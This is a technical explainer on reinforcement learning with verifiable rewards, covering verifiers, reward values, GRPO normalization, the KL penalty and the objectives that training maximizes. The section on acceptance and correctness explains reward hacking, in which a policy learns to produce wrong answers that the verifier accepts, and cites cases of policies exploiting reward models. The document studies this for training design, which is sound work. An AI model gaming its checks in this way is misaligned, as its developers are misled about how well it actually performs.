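# Rewards from task verifiers: what paying for correct and incorrect answers trains a language model to do

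## How a verifier's verdict becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a computer can check. The model writes a response, a checking procedure accepts or rejects it, and the training algorithm makes accepted responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. Developers use it mainly for mathematics, programming and science questions. It is the training stage most closely associated with reasoning models, which write long intermediate working before they answer.

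RLVR grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a second model to predict human preferences and use its scores as the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open language models, introduced the name RLVR for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the preference model with a verification function. The idea is older. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert lists precursors from 2022 and 2023 and calls updating on correct answers "almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning". OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 demonstrated the method's potential, and Lambert says the rest of the industry soon made it a priority.

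*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that the reward takes little computation and needs no human annotation. These practical advantages are much of its appeal. But a verdict carries very little information, and a lot depends on how a developer turns it into numbers.

### One prompt through the loop

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) illustrates RLVR with a simple arithmetic problem. Alice starts with 3 apples, buys 2 more and gives 1 to a friend, and the task is to work out how many she has left. The developer stores the reference answer, 4, with the prompt.

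The language model being trained is called the *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. For a prompt $x$, the policy assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. It generates a response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

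The training program first samples several responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, and *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, both report 16 samples per question. Suppose the program samples five responses to the question about Alice's apples, and the prompt tells the policy to put its final answer in a box. The box, a convention from mathematical typesetting, lets a simple pattern search find the answer however the working is written.

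| Working in the response | Extracted answer | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 2 = 5, then 5 − 1 = 4 | 4 | accepted | 1 | +2 |
| 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 6 | rejected | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 + 2 = 5, gift left out | 5 | rejected | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 − 1 = 2, purchase left out | 2 | rejected | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 + 2 = 5, then one fewer is four | "four" | rejected | 0 | −0.5 |

The *verifier* is the program or model that accepts or rejects each response. In this example it compares two strings, so it rejects the last response, which is right but spells out its answer. The *success probability* of a prompt is the chance that a response sampled from the policy passes the verifier. One of the five responses here passes, which gives a rough estimate of 0.2.

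The verdict then becomes a number:

$$
r(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_c(x) & \text{if the verifier accepts } y\\ r_w(x) & \text{if the verifier rejects } y\end{cases}
\qquad\text{with } r_c(x) > r_w(x).
$$

These two values are the *endpoint rewards*, and the difference $r_c(x) - r_w(x)$ is the *reward gap*. The subscripts stand for "correct" and "wrong", but the verifier determines only whether a response passes its check. In the table, the endpoint rewards are 1 and 0, so the reward gap is 1.

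Both values depend on the task $x$ because a developer can set different rewards for different tasks. Errors may matter more on some tasks, such as giving a drug dose, than on others, such as naming a film. Tasks also differ in how easily a guess succeeds. The training data for *DeepSeek-R1* include 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each, so a blind guess passes between an eighth and a quarter of the time, while a blind guess at a numerical answer almost never does. DeepSeek used a binary reward for both. To make the average reward for a blind guess among four options zero, a developer could keep $r_c = 1$ and set $r_w = -1/3$, since $\tfrac14 \cdot 1 + \tfrac34 \cdot (-\tfrac13) = 0$.

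Most algorithms do not use the reward directly. They convert it into an *advantage*, the number that multiplies a response's update, usually by subtracting some baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind R1, takes the baseline from the other responses to the same prompt. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$,

$$
A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.
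$$

The mean of the five rewards is 0.2 and their standard deviation is 0.4. The accepted response therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2, and each rejected response gets (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. The negative advantage trains the model away from the rejected responses, even though their reward was zero. Rewards of +1 and −1 would have produced the same five advantages. If all five responses had passed, or all five had failed, every reward would equal the mean and the prompt would provide no training signal. *DAPO* therefore samples extra prompts and discards those whose responses are all correct or all incorrect.

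Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that *Tulu 3* uses, takes its baseline from a separate value model, which predicts the final reward from a partly written response. GRPO has no value model. DeepSeek argues against using one because a long response may revise or contradict its earlier steps, which makes the final reward hard to predict from a partial response.

The last step changes the parameters. In its simplest form the update is

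$$
\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),
$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y_i$ more likely. A positive advantage moves the policy in that direction and a negative one moves it the opposite way. The program then draws fresh responses, usually to other prompts, and repeats the cycle. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version of R1 that had no supervised fine-tuning first, for 10,400 such steps with 32 questions in each.

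Practical versions limit the size of each update. PPO and GRPO do this by clipping, which compares a token's new probability with its old one and stops rewarding further change once the ratio leaves a set range. With the common range of 0.8 to 1.2, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping takes effect, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1 without reaching the limit. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 1.28 to give rare tokens more room.

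### One reward for the whole response

The verifier normally gives its verdict once, after the response has ended. Zhu and colleagues describe the usual convention, in which every token in the response receives the same reward. The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum with one term per token, so the single advantage $A_i$ multiplies every term.

The apples example shows how coarse this is. Three of the five responses contain the correct step 3 + 2 = 5. The step receives a push of +2 in the accepted response and −0.5 in each of the two rejected ones, for a net push of +1 if all tokens count equally. The net push is positive because the step appears in the only accepted response but in just two of the four rejected ones. The algorithm has no other evidence that the step is sound, and if the first response had also failed, there would have been no push.

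The designer also chooses how much weight each token gets. GRPO, in the form *DAPO* describes, averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, so a token in a 10,000-token response carries a hundredth of the weight of a token in a 100-token response with the same advantage. *DAPO* found that this penalized long, repetitive gibberish too weakly, and gave every token in the batch equal weight instead.

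The same arrangement is now used for much longer tasks. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model as an agent on software tasks, where it makes a series of tool calls before a verifier checks the result. The final verdict affects every token in that series through the advantage. A failed tool call also brings a deduction of 0.05, which applies only to the tokens of that step.

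### The KL penalty

Many recipes also charge the policy for moving away from where it began. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$
D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],
$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the policy at the start of training. The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model makes rare. The *KL penalty* is this quantity times a weight $\beta$. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, write the resulting objective compactly:

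$$
\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).
$$

Suppose training raises the success probability on the apples problem from 0.2 to 0.8 without changing the relative odds among the accepted responses or among the rejected ones. The divergence is about 0.83. At $\beta = 0.05$, the weight in the final 8-billion-parameter run of *Tulu 3*, the penalty is about 0.04 units of reward. At $\beta = 0.001$, the weight in *DeepSeek-R1*, it is less than a thousandth of a unit.

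DeepSeek weakened this constraint further by replacing the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty measures distance from a recent checkpoint. *DAPO* removed the penalty altogether, on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway.

### What each kind of verifier compares

An answer matcher compares the extracted final answer with a reference answer. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the verifier in *Tulu 3* takes the last number in the response and checks whether it exactly matches the reference. Answers to competition mathematics problems are harder to match because the same quantity can be written in many ways. *DAPO* avoids this problem by rewriting its questions so that every answer is an integer. For example, if the original answer has the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the answer to the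 rewritten question is $a+b+c$.

Some tasks have no single reference answer but do have rules that any good response must satisfy. The instruction-following prompts in *Tulu 3* contain such constraints, and each constraint template has its own checking function. In the mazes used by *Learning to Correct* (2026), the verifier simulates the proposed moves and accepts them if they reach the goal without crossing a wall or leaving the grid. Lambert recalls that the method was nearly called "RL with Ground Truth rewards", and that "verifiable" fitted better because a checking function can accept many different solutions.

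Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. For example, a Fibonacci function should return 55 for the tenth number. Most setups give a reward only if every test passes, though some give partial credit for each test. For software repair, the verifier in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* runs the repository's own test suite on the model's patch. Tests can also be scarce. DeepSeek collected 7,655 contest problems whose official tests were not public and had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs. It then threw out tests that known-correct submissions failed and, from the rest, kept those that caught known-incorrect ones.

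A proof checker compares a formal proof with a formal statement. Lean, a widely used proof language, has a small core program that checks each inference. Gupta and Joshi stress that passing this check shows that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, which may not capture the problem its author had in mind. Checkers for program correctness similarly test a program against a formal specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trains a model to write code in Dafny, a language whose tools perform this test. It gives partial credit for code that builds but does not verify, so the reward can rise without more programs being verified. These checkers do not cover ordinary written proofs, which DeepSeek left out of its training data because their correctness is hard to determine.

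The remaining verifiers are language models acting as judges. A reference-based judge reads the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, and decides whether the two answers agree. Unlike a string matcher, it can recognise that "four" and "4" are the same. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose training pairs each prompt with a task-specific verifier. It compares judges of this type with a standard rule-based matcher on science and mathematics tasks, and after 450 training steps the judges were ahead by 2.0% on average. DeepSeek used a reference-based judge more cautiously, to select examples for supervised fine-tuning. It kept neural reward models out of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them.

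A judge with a rubric checks the response against a list of criteria. For research reports, the Step 3.5 Flash judge receives the query, the rubric and the candidate reports, and marks criteria as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. Rubric grades are "verifiable" only in a loose sense, because someone has to choose the criteria and a model has to interpret them. With three grades, the developer also needs either more than two reward values or a threshold that reduces the grades to accept or reject.

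### Reward values in published recipes

Published reward values for correct and incorrect answers vary, often with little explanation. *Tulu 3* chose its value of 10 in pilot experiments and did not tune it further. *DeepSeek-R1* gives 1 for a mathematical answer that matches the reference and 0 otherwise, then adds an equally weighted format reward for placing the reasoning between designated tags. *DAPO* uses +1 and −1, with a length penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at 20,480, so an accepted response of 18,432 tokens receives 0.5.

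Recipes from 2026 still use the plain binary scheme. In the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, the verifier supplies the only positive reward, and all other terms are small deductions. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses the DAPO algorithm but gives rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, so the algorithm does not determine the reward values.

| Recipe | Accepted | Rejected | Other terms |
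|---|---|---|---|
| *Tulu 3* | 10 | 0 | −10 if the response does not finish within the token limit |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 1 | 0 | format reward; later also a reward for keeping to one language |
| *DAPO* | +1 | −1 | between 0 and −1 for excessive length |
| *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* | 1.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 for stopping after too few tool calls; −0.05 on the tokens of a failed call |
| *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* | 1 | 0 | a format failure counts as a wrong answer |

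Some schemes use more than two values. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, lists the rewards used in one attempt to reproduce R1: +1 or −1 for format, plus 2 for a matching answer, −1.5 for a mismatch and −2 for an answer that is missing or unreadable. A well-formatted response earns 3 if its answer is right and −0.5 if it is wrong, a gap of 3.5. A badly formatted response with the right answer earns 1, which is still more than a well-formatted response with a wrong answer earns.

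### Acceptance and correctness

These numbers depend on whether the verifier accepts a response, not directly on whether the response is *correct*. A response is correct if it does what the task's designer intended. A verifier can accept an incorrect response or reject a correct one.

A sixth response to the apple problem ignores the purchase, adds the gift instead of subtracting it, and arrives at 3 + 1 = 4. The answer matcher accepts it. The response is correct if the designer cares only about the final number, but it is an error that happened to pass if the designer wants valid working. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that deciding what counts as correct is a choice, and that this choice determines what counts as a verifier error. The table assumes a designer who wants valid working.

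| | Verifier accepts, reward $r_c(x)$ | Verifier rejects, reward $r_w(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Response is correct** | Accepted correct response: 3 + 2 − 1, boxed as "4" | Rejected correct response (false negative): 3 + 2 − 1, boxed as "four" |
| **Response is incorrect** | Accepted error (false positive): 3 + 1, boxed as "4" | Rejected error: 3 + 2 + 1, boxed as "6" |

Auditors usually report two error rates for a verifier. The false-positive rate is the share of incorrect responses that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects. Both rates have to be measured, and they vary a great deal between verifiers.

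A policy that learns to produce accepted errors is one case of *reward hacking*: behaviour that raises the measured reward while the intended performance falls or stalls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They describe reward hacking as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy reward "leads to poor performance according to the true reward function". They then define when this is possible. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected totals that policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

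$$
J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').
$$

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy score but lowers the true score. Their example is a robot that should clean three rooms of equal value but earns its proxy reward only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic gives a proxy score of 1 and a true score of 1. Cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen gives a proxy score of 0 and a true score of 2, so the worse result gets the higher proxy score.

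In RLVR the proxy reward is acceptance by the verifier and the true reward is correctness. The pair is hackable if the verifier accepts even one incorrect response. Suppose one policy writes the valid solution half the time and answers 6 the other half, so the verifier accepts 50% of its responses and 50% are correct. Another policy always writes 3 + 1 = 4, and the verifier accepts all of its responses although none is correct. Moving from the first policy to the second doubles the reward and removes every correct response. A similar comparison shows that rejecting a single correct response also makes the pair hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove much more generally that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair is unhackable only if the two functions rank every policy identically or one of them is constant.

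*Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises this standard as too restrictive to separate reasonable proxies from bad ones, and argues that a usable definition should also name a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. The objection seems fair for RLVR. Nearly every practical verifier is hackable in the formal sense, so the label is of little help in predicting whether a model will find the flaw in a given training run.

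Reward hacking can occur even when the verifier makes no errors. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) trains small models to pick out the smallest sufficient set of features and scores every answer with an exact procedure. The first version of the reward gave more weight to including the needed features than to leaving out the rest. Within 25 training steps, the reward rose by 0.012, but the share of exactly minimal answers fell from 58% to 33% and the average number of surplus features grew from 0.5 to 2.0. The verifier had measured everything correctly, and the fault lay in how the reward weighted its measurements. The corrected reward put most of its weight on exact minimality and penalized each surplus feature.

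## What theory says the two reward values determine

The recipes in the previous section assign correct and incorrect answers rewards of 1 and 0, 10 and 0, or +1 and −1. In the simplest version of RLVR, with fresh samples and no KL penalty, most of this variation has no effect on what the policy learns on average. The size of the gap between the two rewards matters only relative to something else, such as the weight of a KL penalty or the gap on another task.

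### Expected reward and the success probability

Take one prompt $x$ and let $p$ be the policy's success probability on it. The policy earns $r_c$ with probability $p$ and $r_w$ the rest of the time, so its expected reward is

$$
p\,r_c + (1-p)\,r_w = r_w + (r_c - r_w)\,p .
$$

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, analyse rewards of 1 and 0, for which the expected reward is $p$ itself. For any other pair, $r_w$ is a constant that does not depend on the policy's parameters, and the gradient is

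$$
\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = (r_c - r_w)\,\nabla_\theta\, p .
$$

Adding the same constant to both rewards therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and multiplying both by a constant only scales it. Rewards of 1 and 0, 0 and −1, or 5 and 4 all give the same expected gradient, while +1 and −1 double it. Changing the rewards from 1 and 0 to 0 and −1 does not deter wrong answers more strongly, because the policy always has to produce some response, so any probability it takes away from rejected responses goes to accepted ones.

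The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the general rule that subtracting a baseline from the reward does not change the expected gradient, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. Because a policy's probabilities always sum to one, the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own samples is zero, and so is any constant times that average.

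Adding the same constant to both rewards changes the noise in the updates but not their average. Suppose a policy can give only two responses, one that passes, with probability $p$, and one that fails, and a single parameter sets the log-odds between them. At $p = 0.2$, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.8 for the passing response and −0.2 for the failing one. With rewards of 1 and 0, one sample in five produces an update of 0.8 on average, and the rest produce no update. With rewards of 0 and −1, four samples in five produce an update of 0.2 on average, and the rest produce no update. The average update is 0.16 in both cases, but the variance of a single update is 16 times larger with rewards of 1 and 0. At $p = 0.8$ the comparison reverses, which is one reason algorithms use a baseline that adapts to the prompt.

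Li and Ng calculate that the variance of the update with 0/1 rewards and no baseline is on the order of $p(1-p)$, and they warn of instability when $p$ is small. This variance shrinks as $p$ falls, but its ratio to the square of the average update, $(1-p)/p$, grows from 1 at $p = 0.5$ to 99 at $p = 0.01$. They also prove that a policy certain of one wrong answer has an expected gradient of zero. Lowering $r_w$ does not help, because a policy that always gives the same response never samples a better one.

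The invariance also applies when the two rewards differ in size. Weighted-REINFORCE, a method from Zhu and colleagues, scales the updates from accepted responses by a coefficient $\lambda$. *AGPO* (2026) describes this as a reward of $+\lambda$ for a correct response and −1 for an incorrect one. Reducing $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.1 reduces the gap between the rewards from 2 to 1.1, so the expected gradient keeps its direction but becomes 45% shorter. Any further effect of $\lambda$ must come from something the expected gradient leaves out, such as sampling noise or repeated updates on the same responses.

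If the gap between the two rewards is the same for every prompt and there is no KL penalty, scaling the gap has the same effect as scaling the step size. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, mostly removes even this effect because it divides each update by a running measure of the gradient's size.

### The gap against the KL penalty

A KL penalty gives the gap something to compete with. Kim and colleagues state the policy that maximizes the penalized objective:

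$$
\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},
$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. They use 0/1 rewards, but the formula holds for any pair. Let $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the reference model's success probability. Summing over the accepted responses gives $p^* = p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r_c/\beta}/Z$, and summing over the rejected ones gives $1 - p^* = (1-p_{\mathrm{ref}})\,e^{r_w/\beta}/Z$. Dividing the first by the second removes $Z$:

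$$
\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r_c - r_w}{\beta}\right).
$$

The best policy's odds of success are the starting model's odds multiplied by $e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is the reward for a correct answer minus the reward for an incorrect one. Suppose the starting model succeeds 20% of the time, so its odds are 0.25, and $\beta = 0.5$. Rewards of 0 and 1 multiply the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which gives a success probability of about 0.65. Rewards of −1 and +1 multiply them by $e^4$, or about 54.6, which gives about 0.93. Rewards of −1 and 0 give 0.65 again, because the best policy depends only on the difference between the rewards. Doubling $g$ has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$.

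A developer can also use the formula to find the reward gap needed to reach a target success probability. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.9 multiplies the odds by 891, whose natural logarithm is about 6.8. The gap must therefore be about $6.8\beta$, which is 3.4 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.34 at $\beta = 0.05$.

In *Tulu 3*, the reward gap is 10 and $\beta$ is 0.05, so their ratio is 200, and $e^{200}$ is about $10^{87}$. At the optimum, the policy would almost always solve even a prompt that the starting model solves once in a billion attempts. A penalty this weak can slow training or change the path it takes, but it does not meaningfully limit how often the policy can succeed. Real training stops well before the optimum, and a network that shares parameters across prompts may be unable to represent the optimal policy.

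The formula determines only the total probability of the accepted responses. Each accepted response's probability is multiplied by the same factor, so as the gap between the two reward values grows very large, the trained model approaches the starting model with its rejected responses filtered out.

### The gap as a task weight

Training sets contain many prompts, and the gap can differ between them. Without any normalization, the expected gradient over the whole set is

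$$
\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_c(x) - r_w(x))\,\nabla_\theta\, p(x)\big],
$$

so each task's gap acts as its weight. If questions about drug doses have a gap of 5 and questions about films a gap of 1, an average drug-dose prompt counts as much as five film prompts. A developer could get the same expected gradient by giving both kinds the same gap and sampling drug-dose prompts five times as often.

This changes how the guessing correction from the previous section works. A policy that must choose an option cannot increase its reward by declining to guess. With four options, a reward of −1/3 instead of 0 for a wrong choice widens the gap between the correct and incorrect rewards from 1 to 4/3. This gives those questions a third more weight and otherwise leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

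Task weights do not change the best policy if the model can solve every task. They matter when an update that helps one task hurts another, or when training ends before the model has learned all the tasks.

### What GRPO's normalization cancels

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, and together these two operations remove both reward values. Suppose a fraction $q$ of a group passes. The mean reward is $r_w + (r_c - r_w)q$ and the standard deviation is $(r_c - r_w)\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. An accepted response is $(r_c - r_w)(1-q)$ above the mean, and a rejected one is $(r_c - r_w)q$ below it. The gap cancels in the division:

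$$
A_{\text{accepted}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A_{\text{rejected}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}} .
$$

When two of eight responses are correct, each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58, whichever two reward values the developer chose. These advantages change only if the gap between the two values is comparable to the tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

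GRPO's normalization removes task weights in the same way. A drug-dose question with a gap of 5 gets the same advantages as a film question with a gap of 1 if both have the same number of successes. A developer who wants one task to count more has to sample it more often or multiply its advantages after normalization. Normalization also changes the trade-off with the KL penalty, which is now weighed against the normalized advantage instead of the original reward.

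A group in which all eight responses are wrong provides no training signal, even with $r_w = -1$. At $p = 0.01$, a group of eight contains no success 92% of the time. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that, with groups of eight, the hardest prompts contributed to training on an average of 2.14 steps per run and easy prompts on 5.26. When the hardest prompts contributed, dividing by the standard deviation magnified their updates by about 17% more than those of easy prompts, so their main disadvantage was that they contributed on fewer steps.

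Other algorithms preserve more of the effect of the gap between the two rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that reinforcement learning usually normalizes advantages across a whole batch instead of one question at a time. Batch normalization removes a scale factor common to all tasks but preserves the ratio between one task's gap and another's. Their algorithm, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, its advantages are +0.75 and −0.25 for rewards of 1 and 0, and +1.5 and −0.5 for rewards of +1 and −1. Doubling the gap doubles the advantages, so the gap again acts as a weight on the task.

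### Which function of the success probability training maximizes

Normalization also has an effect that does not depend on the reward values. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that the choice of advantage determines which function of $p$ the algorithm maximizes. They consider algorithms that sample $M$ responses to a prompt and give each one a weight based on its own verdict and on $s$, the number of the other $M-1$ responses that passed. Let $b_s$ be the weight of an accepted response and $a_s$ the weight of a rejected one. The expected update is then $w(p)\,\nabla_\theta\, p$, where

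$$
w(p) = \sum_{s=0}^{M-1} (b_s - a_s)\binom{M-1}{s} p^s (1-p)^{M-1-s} .
$$

This is the average of $b_s - a_s$ over the possible numbers of other successes. The algorithm performs gradient ascent on a function $h(p)$ whose slope is $w(p)$. Only the difference between the two weights appears in the formula, so the shift invariance of plain rewards extends to this family of algorithms.

If accepted responses always have weight 1 and rejected ones weight 0, then $w(p) = 1$ and the algorithm maximizes $p$ itself. For GRPO with large groups, $w(p) = 1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the slope of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, so GRPO maximizes that function. If GRPO divided by the variance instead of the standard deviation, it would maximize roughly the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Rejection sampling averages the gradient over only the accepted responses, which maximizes a function close to $\log p$ that gets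 closer as $M$ grows.

All of these functions increase with the success probability $p$, but they differ in how much a small improvement in $p$ raises their value on a hard prompt compared with an easier one. The figures below for groups of 16 come from the exact formula.

| Method | Function maximized | Weight at $p=0.01$ | Weight at $p=0.5$ | Weight at $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 or 0, no normalization | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
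| GRPO, very large groups | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 10.1 | 2 | 10.1 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | close to the above | 3.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Rejection sampling, 16 samples | roughly $\log p$ | 14.9 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Exact logarithm | $\log p$ | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |

An improvement at $p = 0.01$ thus counts the same as one at $p = 0.5$ under plain rewards, about five times as much under idealized GRPO, and 50 times as much under the logarithm. Liu and colleagues call GRPO's extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a difficulty bias. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the same U-shaped curve, lowest at $p = 0.5$, and argues that the bias is not an accidental side effect, because it is the slope of the arcsine function.

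The effect is considerably weaker at the group sizes used in practice. In a group of 16 samples, an accepted response's advantage is at most $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$, which it reaches when it is the only success, compared with $\sqrt{99} \approx 9.9$ in a large group at $p = 0.01$. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses groups that contain at least one success and one failure, and shows that advantages estimated from these groups are too low for correct responses on hard prompts. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but doesn't remove it.

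The update is the product of the weight $w(p)$ and the gradient $\nabla_\theta\, p$, which tends to be small when success is rare. In the two-response example above, the gradient equals $p(1-p)$, or 0.0099 at $p = 0.01$ and 0.25 at $p = 0.5$. Idealized GRPO therefore makes an update of 0.10 on the hard prompt and 0.5 on the medium one. The logarithm makes updates of 0.99 and 0.5, and is the only one of the three objectives that makes a larger update on the hard prompt than on the medium one. The small gradient on hard prompts may explain why *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) measured larger gradients on easy problems and argues that they dominate training, although GRPO's weights are largest for both very easy and very hard problems.

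Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to $p$ itself. The choice does not change the best policy for a single question. Nor does it change the best policy for a whole training set if the model is flexible enough, since putting all the probability on correct answers then maximizes every version. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions in classification, where the better one varies by task, and acknowledge that the practical effects on a mixture of questions are hard to guess. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does report benefits from weighting prompts unevenly, particularly when a model learns a task from scratch.

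### GRPO with a KL penalty

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, combines GRPO's advantages with the KL penalty and follows the success probability from one round of training to the next. In each round, the policy of the previous round supplies the success probability $p_{n-1}$ that sets the two advantages. The new policy then maximizes the expected advantage minus the KL penalty. The difference between the advantages is

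$$
\sqrt{\frac{1-p_{n-1}}{p_{n-1}}} + \sqrt{\frac{p_{n-1}}{1-p_{n-1}}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}} ,
$$

and this takes the place of the reward gap in the odds formula:

$$
\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1}) + \varepsilon}}\right).
$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the expression finite when the success probability is 0 or 1. In effect, GRPO replaces the developer's gap with one that is about 2 when half the responses pass and grows as the success probability approaches 0 or 1.

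With $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ again at 0.2 and $\beta = 1$, the first round raises the success probability to 0.75. The next rounds lower it to 0.72 and 0.70, and it settles near 0.68, a fixed point (a value that the formula maps to itself). With $\beta = 0.5$, the first round raises the probability to 0.97, and later rounds bring it almost to 1. The developer's choice of rewards doesn't affect either result.

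Mroueh proves that if the starting model succeeds on a prompt sometimes but not always, every fixed point lies above $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If the starting model has no chance of success on a prompt, its success probability stays at zero. The proof does not guarantee that training converges. There can be several fixed points, and the convergence theorem applies only near one of them and under a condition on $\beta$. The analysis also leaves out clipping and assumes that each round finds the exact optimum, though a further theorem allows for small errors.

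Mroueh trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K with $\beta = 0.1$. Its average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, but the rate barely changed on questions where it started at zero. The direction of change agrees with the theorem, but the theorem predicts a much larger increase. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula multiplies the odds of success by at least $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, in every round, so almost any question with some initial success should end near 100%. Mroueh attributes the gap to computational and statistical errors. The test questions were also different from the training questions. The fixed point therefore seems useful for predicting the direction in which GRPO changes the success rate, but not the rate a short training run will reach.

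### Maximum likelihood as the objective

Davis and Recht treat the logarithm as one option among many. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that $\log p$ is the right objective and that developers maximize $p$ only because the logarithm is hard to estimate from samples. Training a supervised classifier maximizes the log-probability of the correct label. A language model trained with a verifier also has some probability $p$ of answering correctly, so the natural counterpart is to maximize $\log p$.

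The derivation of its method, MaxRL, starts from the series

$$
\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k} .
$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ independent samples all fail. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct, which here means that it passes the verifier, so it equals $1 - (1-p)^k$. Taking gradients gives

$$
\nabla_\theta \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}k .
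$$

The first term is the gradient of $p$, which ordinary reinforcement learning with 0/1 rewards follows. The later terms reward the policy for succeeding at least once in several attempts, and they matter most when success is rare. Raising $p$ by 0.01 adds 0.69 to $\log p$ if $p$ starts at 0.01, but only about 0.02 if it starts at 0.5.

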